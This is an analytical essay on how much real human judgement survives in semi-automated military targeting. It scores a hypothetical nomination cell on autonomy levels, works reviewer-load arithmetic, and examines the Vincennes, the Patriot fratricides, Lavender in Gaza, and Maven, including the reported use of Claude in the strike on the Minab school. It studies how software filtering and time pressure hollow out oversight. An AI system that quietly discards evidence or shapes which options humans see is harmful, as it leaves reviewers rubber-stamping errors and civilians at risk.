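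*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) tested a similar division of an attack. Twelve professional pilots flew a simulator while also monitoring and targeting. In one condition they did everything by hand. In another the computer found and identified the target, chose the weapon and released it. In an intermediate condition, much like the nomination cell, the computer located and identified the target and the pilot kept final control over releasing the weapon. The pilots made larger tracking errors in the manual condition than in either automated one, so handing over part of the targeting seems to have freed them to fly better. Tracking error doesn't measure how well the pilots who controlled the weapon's release judged the targets, which is what we would want to know about the reviewers.

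### A rule that the cell obeys

Marra and McNeil suggest that regulations could bar any system from operating above level 5 when shooting, even if it were technically able to, so that it could shoot only with a human's approval.

The nomination cell obeys this rule because a reviewer approves every target and a human crew fires. But the software selects the evidence at level 8 and interprets it at level 7, so it has done most of the work of telling a launcher from a lorry before a reviewer is involved. The rule does not address how this affects the reviewer's choice.

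Annett and Giordano (2026), researchers at the US National Defense University, attack the idea behind such rules in *Synthesized Command & Control*. They call the usual assurance, that no machine can use lethal force without human approval, "as obvious as it is wrong". They argue that by the time an AI system prompts someone to approve or veto a strike, it is far too late in the process.

That is too strong as a general claim. A reviewer who knows that the building became a school last month can still stop the strike, at level 5 by not pressing a button. But Annett and Giordano are right that a late approval cannot bring back a possibility the software discarded earlier. If the software drops a sensor reading that suggests a civilian vehicle, the reviewer has no reason to object.

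Marra and McNeil intended the level-5 rule to work alongside others. Because their method separates the stages, it also allows rules about the earlier ones. A machine on a "kill" mission might have to observe for longer, or use more kinds of sensor, whenever a first scan suggests, perhaps from a person's height or gait, that children may be present. The law could also require a minimum confidence before the machine may choose to act. In the nomination cell, an equivalent rule might require showing the original footage with every nomination, which would bring the observe stage down from level 8 to level 7. Marra and McNeil concede that no set of rules can be foolproof and that the stages may not separate perfectly, since the OODA loop is a simplification.

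They also note that a regime focused mainly on accountability could let machines make even the decision to kill, provided a human answers for the errors. The level-5 rule is therefore one option among several, suited to people who care about permission.

### From approval to veto

Suppose the cell's commander, under pressure to strike faster, moves the decide stage from level 5 to level 6. The reviewers now have a limited time to veto each nomination before the software passes it to the crew. The staff and software stay the same, and the only change on the screen is that a countdown replaces the "approve" button.

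Moving from level 5 to level 6 changes the effect of doing nothing. Say that in a busy hour, with the same effort at either level, the reviewers reach a view on 45 of the 60 nominations and never get to the other 15. At level 5 those 15 stay in the queue and nobody attacks them. At level 6 all 15 go to the crew. If one in ten is wrong, the crew receives about three wrong targets every two hours that no reviewer has considered.

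Other kinds of inaction have the same result. If a screen freezes or a reviewer leaves the room, the cell stops nominating at level 5 but continues at level 6. Moving to level 6 therefore means that inattention leads to wrongful strikes instead of missed launchers, and whoever chose that setting has taken a position on which error is worse, whether or not they meant to.

Marra and McNeil write that the difference between prior approval and a veto is "more than semantic". They cite legal scholarship on default rules, which suggests that the choice of default may affect the outcome. That scholarship is not about weapons, so it supports the general point but does not show how large the effect would be in a targeting cell.

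In *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"*, Leins argues that merely being on the loop will almost certainly not enable anyone to pause, reflect, question and stop a system once it is active. She contrasts this with the case of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. A limited veto does allow a person to stop a strike, but someone else has set how long that person has to reflect.

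Moving from level 5 to level 6 also changes the records. At level 5, the record of an approval shows who pressed the button and when, but at level 6 it usually shows only that nobody vetoed the nomination. An investigator cannot tell from this whether the reviewer studied the target and agreed, looked and was unsure, or was dealing with another nomination. A force that moves to level 6 should at least log which nominations a reviewer opened.

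The crew still fires by hand, so if we draw the cycle around the firing alone, a human decides to shoot and the cell appears to satisfy the level-5 rule even after the change. A cycle drawn from sensor data to impact also includes the software, which now forwards targets that nobody has approved. The only remaining check is the crew, who may well assume that a reviewer approved them. Drawing the wider boundary prompts an analyst to ask what the crew has been told.

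### Redrawing the map

These scores describe the cell on one day. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) explain why the scores will not stay accurate. As a system proves fast and consistent, the people who use it question it less and accept it more. They may move from making decisions to supervising them while keeping the same formal authority.

In the second part of the essay, Annett and Giordano set out their own five levels, from "assistive" AI that gathers data and makes recommendations to systems that direct themselves across complex environments. In their account, human judgement shifts into design and policy as autonomy increases, rather than disappearing, and people lose deliberation at the moment of action. They describe the effects on people's thinking as measurable but give no measurements, so for any particular cell their account is a hypothesis to check against its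 logs.

In the nomination cell, the observe stage scores 8 because reviewers can ask for the original footage. Suppose they open it for most nominations in the first month and for almost none by the sixth. The design still merits an 8, but reviewers now rarely see the footage, which in practice is close to level 10, even though neither the code nor the orders have changed. Recording two scores for each stage, one for what the design permits and one for what people do, would show this difference.

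Software changes can be just as easy to miss. An update might pass nominations to the crew automatically after 90 seconds if the software's confidence is above 98 per cent, and wait for approval otherwise. The decide stage would then be at level 6 for the high-confidence targets and level 5 for the rest. Because no single score would be right for both, the analyst would need to draw two cycles.

Some systems are designed to change their level of autonomy. Annett and Giordano want commanders to adjust autonomy to the mission, with more human involvement when the risk is high and more automation, with safeguards, when time is short. The Aegis air-defence system on warships already does something similar. Marra and McNeil describe four modes, including "semiautomatic", in which a human decides when and what to shoot, and "casualty", in which the system may fire to save the ship without prior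 authorisation. Each mode needs its own map, because the division of work between human and machine differs.

The last stage of the cycle supplies the starting point for the next one. Annett and Giordano warn that the system that informed a decision may also filter the evidence of its effects, so that commanders infer the outcome instead of observing it. If the nomination software reports that a launcher was destroyed, and then learns from its own report, it can treat a mistaken classification as confirmed. The map should show who checks the result on the ground, or that nobody does. Annett and Giordano call for continuous validation, but acknowledge that forces working at speed will be tempted to skip it because checking uses up some of the time the software saved.

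They do not say when to redraw the map, but the obvious occasions are a software update or a change in the mode, the number of reviewers or the rate of nominations. Reviewers' habits can change without any such event, so the map also needs regular review. Each version should carry a date. An investigator looking into a strike in March needs the map for March, with the software version, mode and reviewers' habits of that time. If the cell has since gone back from level 6 to level 5, a map drawn during the inquiry would show a reviewer approving a target that nobody approved in March.

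## Measuring whether there is time to judge

The map of the nomination cell shows that a reviewer approves every target. Adding times to the map can also show whether the reviewer had a chance to check each target first.

At each stage, the analyst needs to know when an item arrived, when somebody opened it, and when that person finished with it. The time of opening is the easiest to overlook. If a nomination arrives at 9:00 and a reviewer approves it at 9:10, it may have spent nine of those minutes in a queue.

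### Calculating the load

When items arrive in a steady stream, a simple formula shows whether the reviewers can keep up:

load = (arrivals per hour × hours per check) ÷ number of reviewers

At a load of 1, the reviewers have just enough time if they never pause. Above 1, they have to shorten some checks, skip some, or let a queue build up.

The cell's software nominates 60 targets an hour. Its four reviewers handle 15 each, which leaves 4 minutes per target. If a proper check takes 12 minutes, or 0.2 hours, the load is 60 × 0.2 ÷ 4 = 3. The four reviewers can then properly check only 20 targets an hour, and checking all 60 would take 12 reviewers.

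If the cell shortens its checks, every target gets a third of the time it needs. If it skips checks, it properly checks 20 targets an hour and leaves 40 unchecked. If it lets the rest wait, the queue grows by 40 an hour and reaches 320 after an eight-hour shift. Clearing that queue takes another 16 hours even if the software nominates nothing more, and by then many of the vehicles will have moved.

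The load can exceed its hourly average for part of the hour. If 30 of the hour's nominations arrive within ten minutes, the arrival rate during those ten minutes is 180 an hour and the load is 9.

The hardest figure to obtain is how long a proper check takes. It is better to list what a reviewer must establish, then time experienced reviewers doing it under no pressure, than to take the figure from the cell's own logs. If the reviewers are keeping up by spending 4 minutes on each target, the logged time will be 4 minutes. The calculated load will then be exactly 1, and the cell will appear to have enough staff even if a proper check takes longer.

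### Time on the clock and usable time

Even a load below 1 doesn't guarantee that anyone can judge. Usable time is the part of clock time in which a person can attend to the decision and get information that might change it.

Suppose a reviewer has the full 12 minutes but spends 3 answering a radio call about another target and 2 waiting for footage to load, leaving 7. If only a patrol could find out whether a family still lives in the building, those 7 minutes won't help settle that question, though they may be enough to check the building's coordinates. Usable time therefore has to be estimated separately for each fact that matters, and the map should record what else the reviewer was doing and which sources they could reach.

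The load formula is little help when there is only one object to judge and a few minutes to judge it. This often happens in air defence, and official inquiries have reconstructed two cases in detail.

### The USS *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser with the Aegis air-defence system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed the encounter from the ship's data tapes and from testimony. Fogarty and the senior officers who reviewed his findings gave several figures for the time available because they measured from different events.

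| From | To | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ship's radar detects the aircraft 47 nautical miles away | First missile hits | 7 min 8 s |
| Captain learns of a possible threat | He decides to fire | About 3 min 40 s |
| Aircraft comes within about 10 miles | He decides to fire | Under 1 min |
| First report that the aircraft is descending | He decides to fire | 20 to 30 s |

A critic of the captain could quote seven minutes and a defender could quote one, and both would have support in the same file.

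The captain, Will Rogers, could not give his full attention to the aircraft for even the shorter periods. His ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats, which he considered the more immediate threat. A round had jammed in one of its two guns, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear. The turn threw books and loose equipment from the desks in the combat information centre. The internal voice circuits were so busy that people struggled to pass information.

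The ship's system correctly showed the aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting an ordinary identification code that civil aircraft use. But the large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time, so someone had to read it from a smaller display on a console.

Crew members introduced two errors. One operator picked up a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. His equipment was still set to the range of the airfield, which military and civilian aircraft shared, so the code may have come from another aircraft. Later the tactical information coordinator, whose job included relaying aircraft data, began reporting that the aircraft they were tracking was descending. The officer who advised the captain on air threats repeated this without checking his own console, which would have shown the altitude rising.

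The crew could have checked the altitude in a few seconds, but identifying the aircraft was harder. They could not see it, and it did not answer their radio warnings. They had a timetable, but the flight had left 27 minutes late. One officer stood up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him.

Rogers also used some of his time to wait. He had told his superiors that he intended to fire at 20 miles, but he held off because the aircraft was emitting no military radar signals. He received more information while he waited, but the most alarming part of it was false.

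The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that any one piece of information would have settled the issue with so little time left. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired had he relied only on the ship's data system. All three were officers judging other officers, and all three defended the captain's decision on the information he had. Still, the tapes support the central finding that the correct altitude was available on board.

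On the frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, the captain judged that the same aircraft was not a threat. He had noted an altitude of 11,000 feet, and an aircraft of that type had little ability to attack ships. But his judgement was easier to make because the aircraft was not flying towards the *Sides*.

The altitude figure passed from the radar to a console, from the console to the coordinator, then by voice to the air-threat officer and on to the captain. Each person treated the previous person's conclusion as an observation. The figure became wrong between the console and the coordinator's spoken report, and nobody after that compared it with the original. The simple OODA loop is misleading here because it leaves out these handoffs. It would assign observation to the radar, orientation to the crew and decision to the captain, with several minutes for people to think.

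Boyd's full diagram is more useful here because it has an arrow from orientation back to observation. Navy medical specialists suggested that the coordinator, certain that he was watching an F-14 attack, may have rejected data that did not fit. Although time was short, the captain of the *Vincennes* did not hand judgement to an algorithm, but relied on trusted colleagues, whose account displaced accurate data from the machine.

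Crowe recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the defense secretary promised changes to the displays. Such a change lets the captain use more of the time he has, though it doesn't lengthen the encounter.

### The Patriot losses, 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that fires missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people.

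The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March when its descent matched the flight profile of an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming directly towards them. They sent an identification query, but the aircraft did not reply. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports three minutes between the classification and the aircraft's destruction. The figures measure different intervals, so both may be right.

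The British board concluded that the Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, which the aircrew didn't know about. The Patriot battery could send encrypted queries, but it had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft were using. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The crew had a minute to decide, but there was very little they could do in that time. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

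The board found that if the crew had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would therefore have helped even a crew with no way to check anything, although it would have been dangerous if the symbol had been correct. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

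The software mistook the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, investigated both losses, but its full report is secret and its public summary doesn't state how much time was available in this case. The one minute reported for the Tornado can't be assumed to apply to the F/A-18.

In the Tornado's case, it is accurate but misleading to say that a human decided to fire. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, but the symbol on their screen already identified the aircraft as a missile, so they were deciding whether to defend themselves against one. They had no good way to check whether it was a missile at all. The software had therefore done most of the orientation stage, whereas on the *Vincennes* people did it, so the same remedy would not suit both. Aegis needed to display its data where the captain could see them, while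 the Patriot crew needed a source of information other than Patriot.

Hawley (2007), an Army researcher, attributes the losses partly to a gradual change in the operators' job, from controlling the system by hand to supervising an automatic one (*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*). Hawley calls the result automation bias, but traces it to designers, trainers and commanders more than to the crews. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive (*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003), 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles had also weakened other skills, including those needed to keep track of friendly aircraft. Such a crew may need more than a minute for a task that a practised crew could finish in less.

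The Defense Science Board explained that Patriot's automatic design would be needed against heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days over Iraq, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles in airspace where coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The board wanted operators to have more control. It also judged the missile defence a substantial success, since none of the nine missiles caused damage or loss of life to coalition forces. Anyone who proposes to slow such a system down has to account for those nine missiles as well as the two aircraft.

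### The case for speed

Some threats leave no time for human judgement. The C-RAM gun's operator has half a second, which is too short for reflection however the screen is designed. In *Will AI-Driven “Super-OODA Loops” Revolutionise Military Strategy and Operations?* (RSIS, 2025), Michael Raska expects future systems to handle cases such as hypersonic missiles by preset protocols, without waiting for human oversight.

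An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, extends the argument to contests between two forces. Software can cut the time spent observing and orienting to almost nothing, but as long as a person has to decide, the cycle can go no faster than that person. If an adversary lets its machines complete the cycle alone, the side that keeps a human check to protect itself from error may lose because it is slower.

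The article begins with cyber defence, where the figures are clearest. It cites an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first observed use in an attack. That average fell to a year around 2021, a month in 2025, and a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker projects that it will fall to an hour by the end of 2026 and a minute by 2028.

The argument is stronger when a defender has less time. A 12-minute human review takes up less than 1 per cent of a day, so removing it would gain the defender very little. It takes up 20 per cent of an hour, which is a more serious delay, and it is impossible within a minute. The projections may be wrong, but a defender who waits for them to come true will be too late in deciding what to automate.

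The article limits its claim to particular decisions in particular settings, and accepts that people add value in most defence work. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, expect the pressure to spread. They argue that each success moves people further from the decision, first to supervision and then to monitoring a kill switch, and they think only regulation by treaty would prevent this. Their forecast is based on competitive incentives, but the change in the Patriot operators' job fits its first step.

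An analyst can test whether the person at "decide" limits a system's tempo. Suppose the nomination cell's reviewers can properly check 20 targets an hour, but its firing crew can attack only 10. Removing the reviewers would only lengthen the crew's queue, and the software's rate of 60 an hour does not change this. If the crew could attack 60 an hour, the reviewers would be the bottleneck and the argument from speed would have force. The commander would then have to choose between more reviewers, fewer strikes and weaker checks.

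Acting faster gives a force no advantage if it shoots down its own aircraft, and an adversary that removes its human checks takes on the same risk. The case for automatic action is strongest when delay is certain to be harmful and the machine is unlikely to confuse the target with anything else. Incoming mortar rounds come close to meeting both conditions. The Tornado did not, because the Patriot computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have.

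### Giving the saved time to people

Speeding up the early stages can also give people longer to decide. Crowe made this point about Aegis, whose long-range radar gives operators more time to gather data and make considered judgements, though much of that advantage disappears close to an airfield.

Suppose a proper check in the nomination cell takes 12 minutes, with 7 spent finding footage and records and 5 spent weighing them. New software cuts the finding to 1 minute, so a check takes 6. At 60 nominations an hour, the load falls from 3 to 1.5. If the commander also cuts the rate to 20 an hour, each reviewer has 12 minutes per target and can spend 11 of them weighing the evidence, more than twice as long as before. If the commander instead raises the rate to 120, the load returns to 3. The commander's choice of rate therefore determines whether the time saved goes to weighing evidence or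 to checking more targets.

The US Air Force has timed people and machines in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The first ran for two weeks in Las Vegas in April 2025. Operators and software developers worked together on tools to speed up battle management, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*.

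The second experiment took place that August, and the US Air Force described it in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* (2025). According to MeriTalk, teams first watched operations without machine help, then built and tested tools to support the operators. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports that machines made recommendations in under 10 seconds and produced 30 times as many options as human-only teams. According to the US Department of War, two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy similar to people's. In one case, 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, and the department estimated that a single adjustment would have raised this to more than 90 per cent.

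By the load formula, it would take 100 people to keep up with one company's software if each of 6,000 solutions got one minute of review. Nobody would review them that way, so a program would have to rank or filter the options first, and a commander would see perhaps three out of 300 for each problem.

In the third experiment, people and software created courses of action, which are outline plans that account for risk, fuel, timing and routes. According to the US Air Force's *Human machine teaming in battle management*, software produced them in under a minute, and 97 per cent of the best system's plans were viable. People typically took around 19 minutes, and only 48 per cent of their options were considered viable. The difference is large, although it is between the best machine and typical human performance, and the Air Force calls the results initial.

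These figures measure how long it takes to produce a plan, but the reply to the argument from speed depends on how long a commander spends choosing one. Suppose a commander must issue orders within 25 minutes. If the staff take 19 minutes to plan, the commander has 6 left to weigh the options. If software takes 1 minute, the commander has 24. But the commander could also still spend only 6 minutes and issue the orders at minute 7, which would make the force much faster without adding any time for judgement.

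The commander also does not gain all 18 saved minutes for judgement. People who spend 19 minutes building a plan learn where it is weak, and a commander who receives a finished plan may have to spend part of the extra time looking for those weaknesses. Future DASH experiments could measure this by recording when the commander opens the options, what they check, and when the orders go out.

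## Examining how the machine's interpretation shapes the choice

Even a reviewer with plenty of time can weigh only the information they have. In the nomination cell, the reviewers formally make every decision, but the software has already done most of the orienting. If it labels a lorry as a launcher and shows nothing to suggest otherwise, the reviewers will assess the lorry as a launcher.

### Johnson's argument

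Johnson argues that armed forces cannot automate analysis without changing the decision that follows. He starts from Boyd's full loop, in which people orient themselves by combining new information with their culture and experience. Observations mean little until somebody puts them in that context, which in war includes the commander's aims.

An article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, describes a case that shows why interpretation must take purpose into account. Intelligence has located a senior enemy commander in a compound, and a strike would be lawful. But he is in talks with a faction exploring a ceasefire through a back channel. Whether he is mainly a target or mainly a route to a ceasefire depends on what his opponents want, and better imagery would not settle the question.

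Johnson then argues that orientation governs the other stages, and that their results influence how people interpret the next situation. A mistake in orientation can therefore spread through the whole cycle.

Johnson then argues that machine learning orients differently from people. It finds patterns in past data and uses them to fill in missing information. He accepts that this can make standardised work such as satellite navigation and logistics faster and more accurate. But combat situations seldom repeat, and adversaries try to change the rules. People can look for the best explanation of something they have never seen before, whereas a model applies goals and categories that its designers fixed earlier.

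Automating only the analysis therefore still alters the decision. Johnson considers one safeguard, a boundary between machines that predict and people who judge, and thinks training and wargames might help to draw it. He doubts the boundary would hold, because people under stress hand more of their thinking to machines and rivalry between states rewards speed. He asks how much more human agency there is in a decision based on data that algorithms selected and interpreted than in one that a machine carries out alone. He cites the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who argues that a system has power over people's "cognitive intake" if it controls what they see without disclosing what it omitted or rejected.

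The first two steps are persuasive, and they apply equally to a human intelligence staff. The third is weaker. Johnson was writing about systems built for single tasks, and a language model trained on a lot of history and politics is less obviously cut off from context, even if it uses that context badly. He also concedes that human intuition produces biases and blind spots. So his argument gives good reason to think a machine's interpretation changes decisions, but not that it always makes them worse.

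Researchers also disagree about which software to worry about. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) separates systems that process intelligence from systems that nominate targets. Wood and colleagues think the first kind need not displace human judgement about the gravest decisions, while the second may let people offload the choice of who might die. Johnson's argument makes this distinction less firm. Classifying a building as a headquarters counts as processing intelligence, but it strongly influences whether anyone will propose bombing it. Wood and colleagues also note that both kinds of system can make the same mistake.

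### What happens between the sensor and the screen

Suppose the cell's sensors pick up 600 vehicles in an hour and the software nominates 60. The reviewers can reject every wrong nomination, but they cannot choose any of the other 540 vehicles. Their only buttons are "approve" and "reject", so they also cannot choose to watch a vehicle for another hour or send a patrol. War on the Rocks calls this danger the "triage trap", in which software quietly determines which options a commander sees.

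If the reviewers get through only 45 of the 60 vehicles on the list, the order determines which 15 they never consider. Ranking by the software's confidence puts the vehicles that are easiest to recognise at the top, whereas ranking by the number of civilians nearby would put the hardest cases there. Whoever chose the order judged what deserves attention, though they may have thought of it as a matter of screen design.

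Labels influence reviewers more subtly. A reviewer who sees a blurred shape labelled "launcher" may look for a missile tube, while one who is asked what the shape is may notice that it could be a crane. Wood and colleagues point to research on framing effects, in which people choose differently when the same facts are presented differently. Experiments on deference can test how strongly a label pulls a reviewer towards the machine's answer.

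Leaving out evidence can reverse a commander's decision even if no one misreads the evidence that remains. Suppose the evidence on the screen gives odds of 9 to 1 that a vehicle is a launcher, or 90 per cent, but the software has discarded a sensor reading that is 6 times as likely to come from a civilian lorry as from a launcher. Including that reading would reduce the odds to 9 to 6, or 60 per cent. A commander who considers a wrongful strike 4 times as bad as a missed launcher will strike only above 80 per cent. She would therefore approve this strike, but would refuse it if the discarded reading were included.

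Software can also fail to show how uncertain its results are. Suppose that 30 of the hour's nominations each have a 98 per cent chance of being correct and the other 30 each have an 82 per cent chance, but all 60 appear in identical red boxes. On average 6 will be wrong, 5.4 of them in the less certain half. The four reviewers have time for 20 proper checks an hour. If the screen showed the percentages, they could spend all 20 on the less certain half and find 3.6 errors on average. Without the percentages they have to choose at random, and the same skill and effort finds only 2 on average. This assumes that the percentages are accurate and that a proper check never misses an error.

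The power to reject corrects some of these problems better than others. A reviewer who opens the footage can overrule a bad label, but has no reason to ask for the discarded sensor reading without knowing it exists, and the approval will look sensible in the record. An investigator therefore needs to compare what the reviewer saw with what the software had, and then with what was known elsewhere.

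### Lavender in Gaza

Much of what is publicly known about Lavender, an Israeli military system, comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who wrote about it in April 2024 for the sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. He spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers who, according to Common Dreams, had served in the Gaza war and had been directly involved in using AI to generate assassination targets. They said that Lavender marked people and a separate system, Gospel, marked buildings.

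Wood and colleagues, relying mainly on such interviews, explain that Lavender combines signs such as phone call patterns, social media connections and frequent changes of address into a risk score for each person, then ranks people by the inferred likelihood that they pose a threat. According to a Guardian report cited by UPI (2024), Israel used the database to identify 37,000 alleged Hamas targets.

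In an extract published by Longreads (2024), Abraham reported that early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check thoroughly why the software had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One source said that they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to confirm that the person was male, and that human personnel often served only as a "rubber stamp". The army reportedly did this knowing that the system made what the army regarded as errors in about 10 per cent of cases, and that it occasionally marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups.

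The error rate appears to come from the army's own test. According to Ynetnews, sources said that the army approved extensive use of Lavender after an intelligence unit checked a random sample and concluded that the system was 90 per cent accurate. If that rate held across all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people would have been on the list by mistake. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check every name in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. Neither figure is an estimate of how many people the army attacked.

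Checking that a target is male tests the machine's interpretation only very narrowly. It can catch a woman whom the software has marked as a fighter, but not a man wrongly marked because he moves house often and has a militant cousin. Suppose that 10 of every 100 marked people were marked by mistake, and one of those 10 is a woman. The check removes her and leaves 9 errors among 99 people, so the error rate falls only from 10 per cent to about 9.

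Two other reported changes affected officers' options. Fortune (2024) contrasts Lavender with earlier practice, when human assessment limited such strikes to senior operatives. The Conversation describes a third system, Where's Daddy?, which reportedly monitored people Lavender had identified and alerted the military when they returned home, often to their families. Such an alert presents the family home as the place to strike, which greatly affects how many other people are at risk.

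The Israeli army disputes this account. On the day the story appeared, it said it does not use AI to designate people as targets, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. In a statement quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and produce up-to-date information on the operatives of terrorist organisations. It also rejected "outright" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people. Wood and colleagues report Israel's position that a human must approve any lethal action.

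The army's reply disputes what Lavender is for, but a database can still shape orientation. If an officer opens an entry that already describes someone as an operative, the cross-referencing has already supplied an interpretation, whatever the army calls the software. The important question is whether officers then examined the person independently, and the army and Abraham's sources give incompatible accounts of this. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims without access to the systems, but finds that the evidence suggests Israel's use of AI has been more about speed than accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools the army was using in Gaza and concluded that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. If so, even a conscientious officer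 would have started with unreliable information.

### Maven in the Iran war

Two years later, the United States used a much broader system, Palantir's Maven Smart System, in its war with Iran. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports how Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described it. Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified which friendly unit was best placed to strike a given target, and generated courses of action that covered the direction of attack and the munitions. Maven therefore contributed to choosing as well as to observing and orienting.

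US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to officials in a Bloomberg investigation relayed by Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. In earlier conflicts, staff could take hours to prepare a proposed target list and assess whether each target suited the operation's objectives. People familiar with the Pentagon's review said Maven helped cut much of that work to minutes.

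War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leaves about 86 seconds per targeting decision. The arithmetic is right, but 86 seconds is the average interval between strikes, which is little evidence of how long anyone spent on a target. If 50 teams had worked in parallel, each could have spent 72 minutes on every target, and staff may have prepared some of the targets long before the war. To find out how much time people had, we would need to know how many reviewers there were and when they opened each file.

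The role of language models is less clear. War on the Rocks reports that Maven was running Claude, Anthropic's language model, and that the combined system helped to generate and prioritise targets. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. US forces struck 1,000 targets, but the similar numbers do not show that these were the targets Claude suggested. Stanley describes Maven as a whole and does not separate Claude's contribution from that of the image-recognition and data-fusion software.

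Older tests of Maven do not settle how good its interpretation was either. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures predate the war by about two years and measure object recognition, so they cannot be used as an error rate for the 2026 system or for a language model.

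### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 people killed at the school and an adjacent pharmacy, most of them children. Other counts range from just over 150 to 175. In March, a preliminary US military inquiry found that American forces were responsible, according to a New York Times report cited in TRT World's *'One of the most devastating military errors'*. The Pentagon then opened a formal investigation, which was to include interviews with everyone from planners to those who carried out the strike (Michigan Public, 2026).

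The school building had once been part of a military compound. The Washington Post (2026) found from satellite imagery that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. Investigators believe that officers at US Central Command, which ran the operation, generated the strike coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that still listed the school as a military site.

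In 2019 an American analyst recorded the change in a digital intelligence system, according to officials cited in Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. That system had no connection to the main database for developing targets, so the note never reached the people preparing the strike. Staff reviewed the building again in later years without updating the main database. This is a clear case of omission, but the cause was a missing link between two databases, and a team working entirely by hand from the same records would also have lacked the note.

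Sources disagree about how much warning the staff had. Three people told CNN, in a report relayed by The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), that the target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". Bloomberg's sources said that some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence, which it did not do here. Both accounts could be true, because staff might have dismissed alerts that a record was old while assuming that they would get a separate warning if its contents were wrong.

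This evidence does not show that AI chose the school. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported in March that its sources blamed people, and later reporting found no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or independently decided to attack the school. But The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg report from October, says Pentagon investigators found that over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike, alongside flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. Semafor's headline and this finding are compatible if "AI error" means a malfunction and "over-reliance" means that people expected the software to do a check that nobody had assigned to it.

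Palantir told Bloomberg, according to Zee News, that it is not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software caused the error. Central Command staff expected Maven to detect stale intelligence, but Palantir considered this somebody else's job, which left no one responsible for it. A map of the decision cycle that showed "software interprets, human approves" would have hidden this gap, because it would not have listed checking the age of the evidence as a separate task.

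The Pentagon had also cut staff from the teams that map the civilian surroundings of possible targets and develop lower-risk alternatives. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said no one from these teams reviewed the Minab site before the attack. They described a series of preventable lapses, so removing the software would not necessarily have saved the school. A person with time and a reason to look could have found the play area in commercial imagery. The military label probably made checking seem unnecessary, and the order for an overwhelming air assault left less time to do it.

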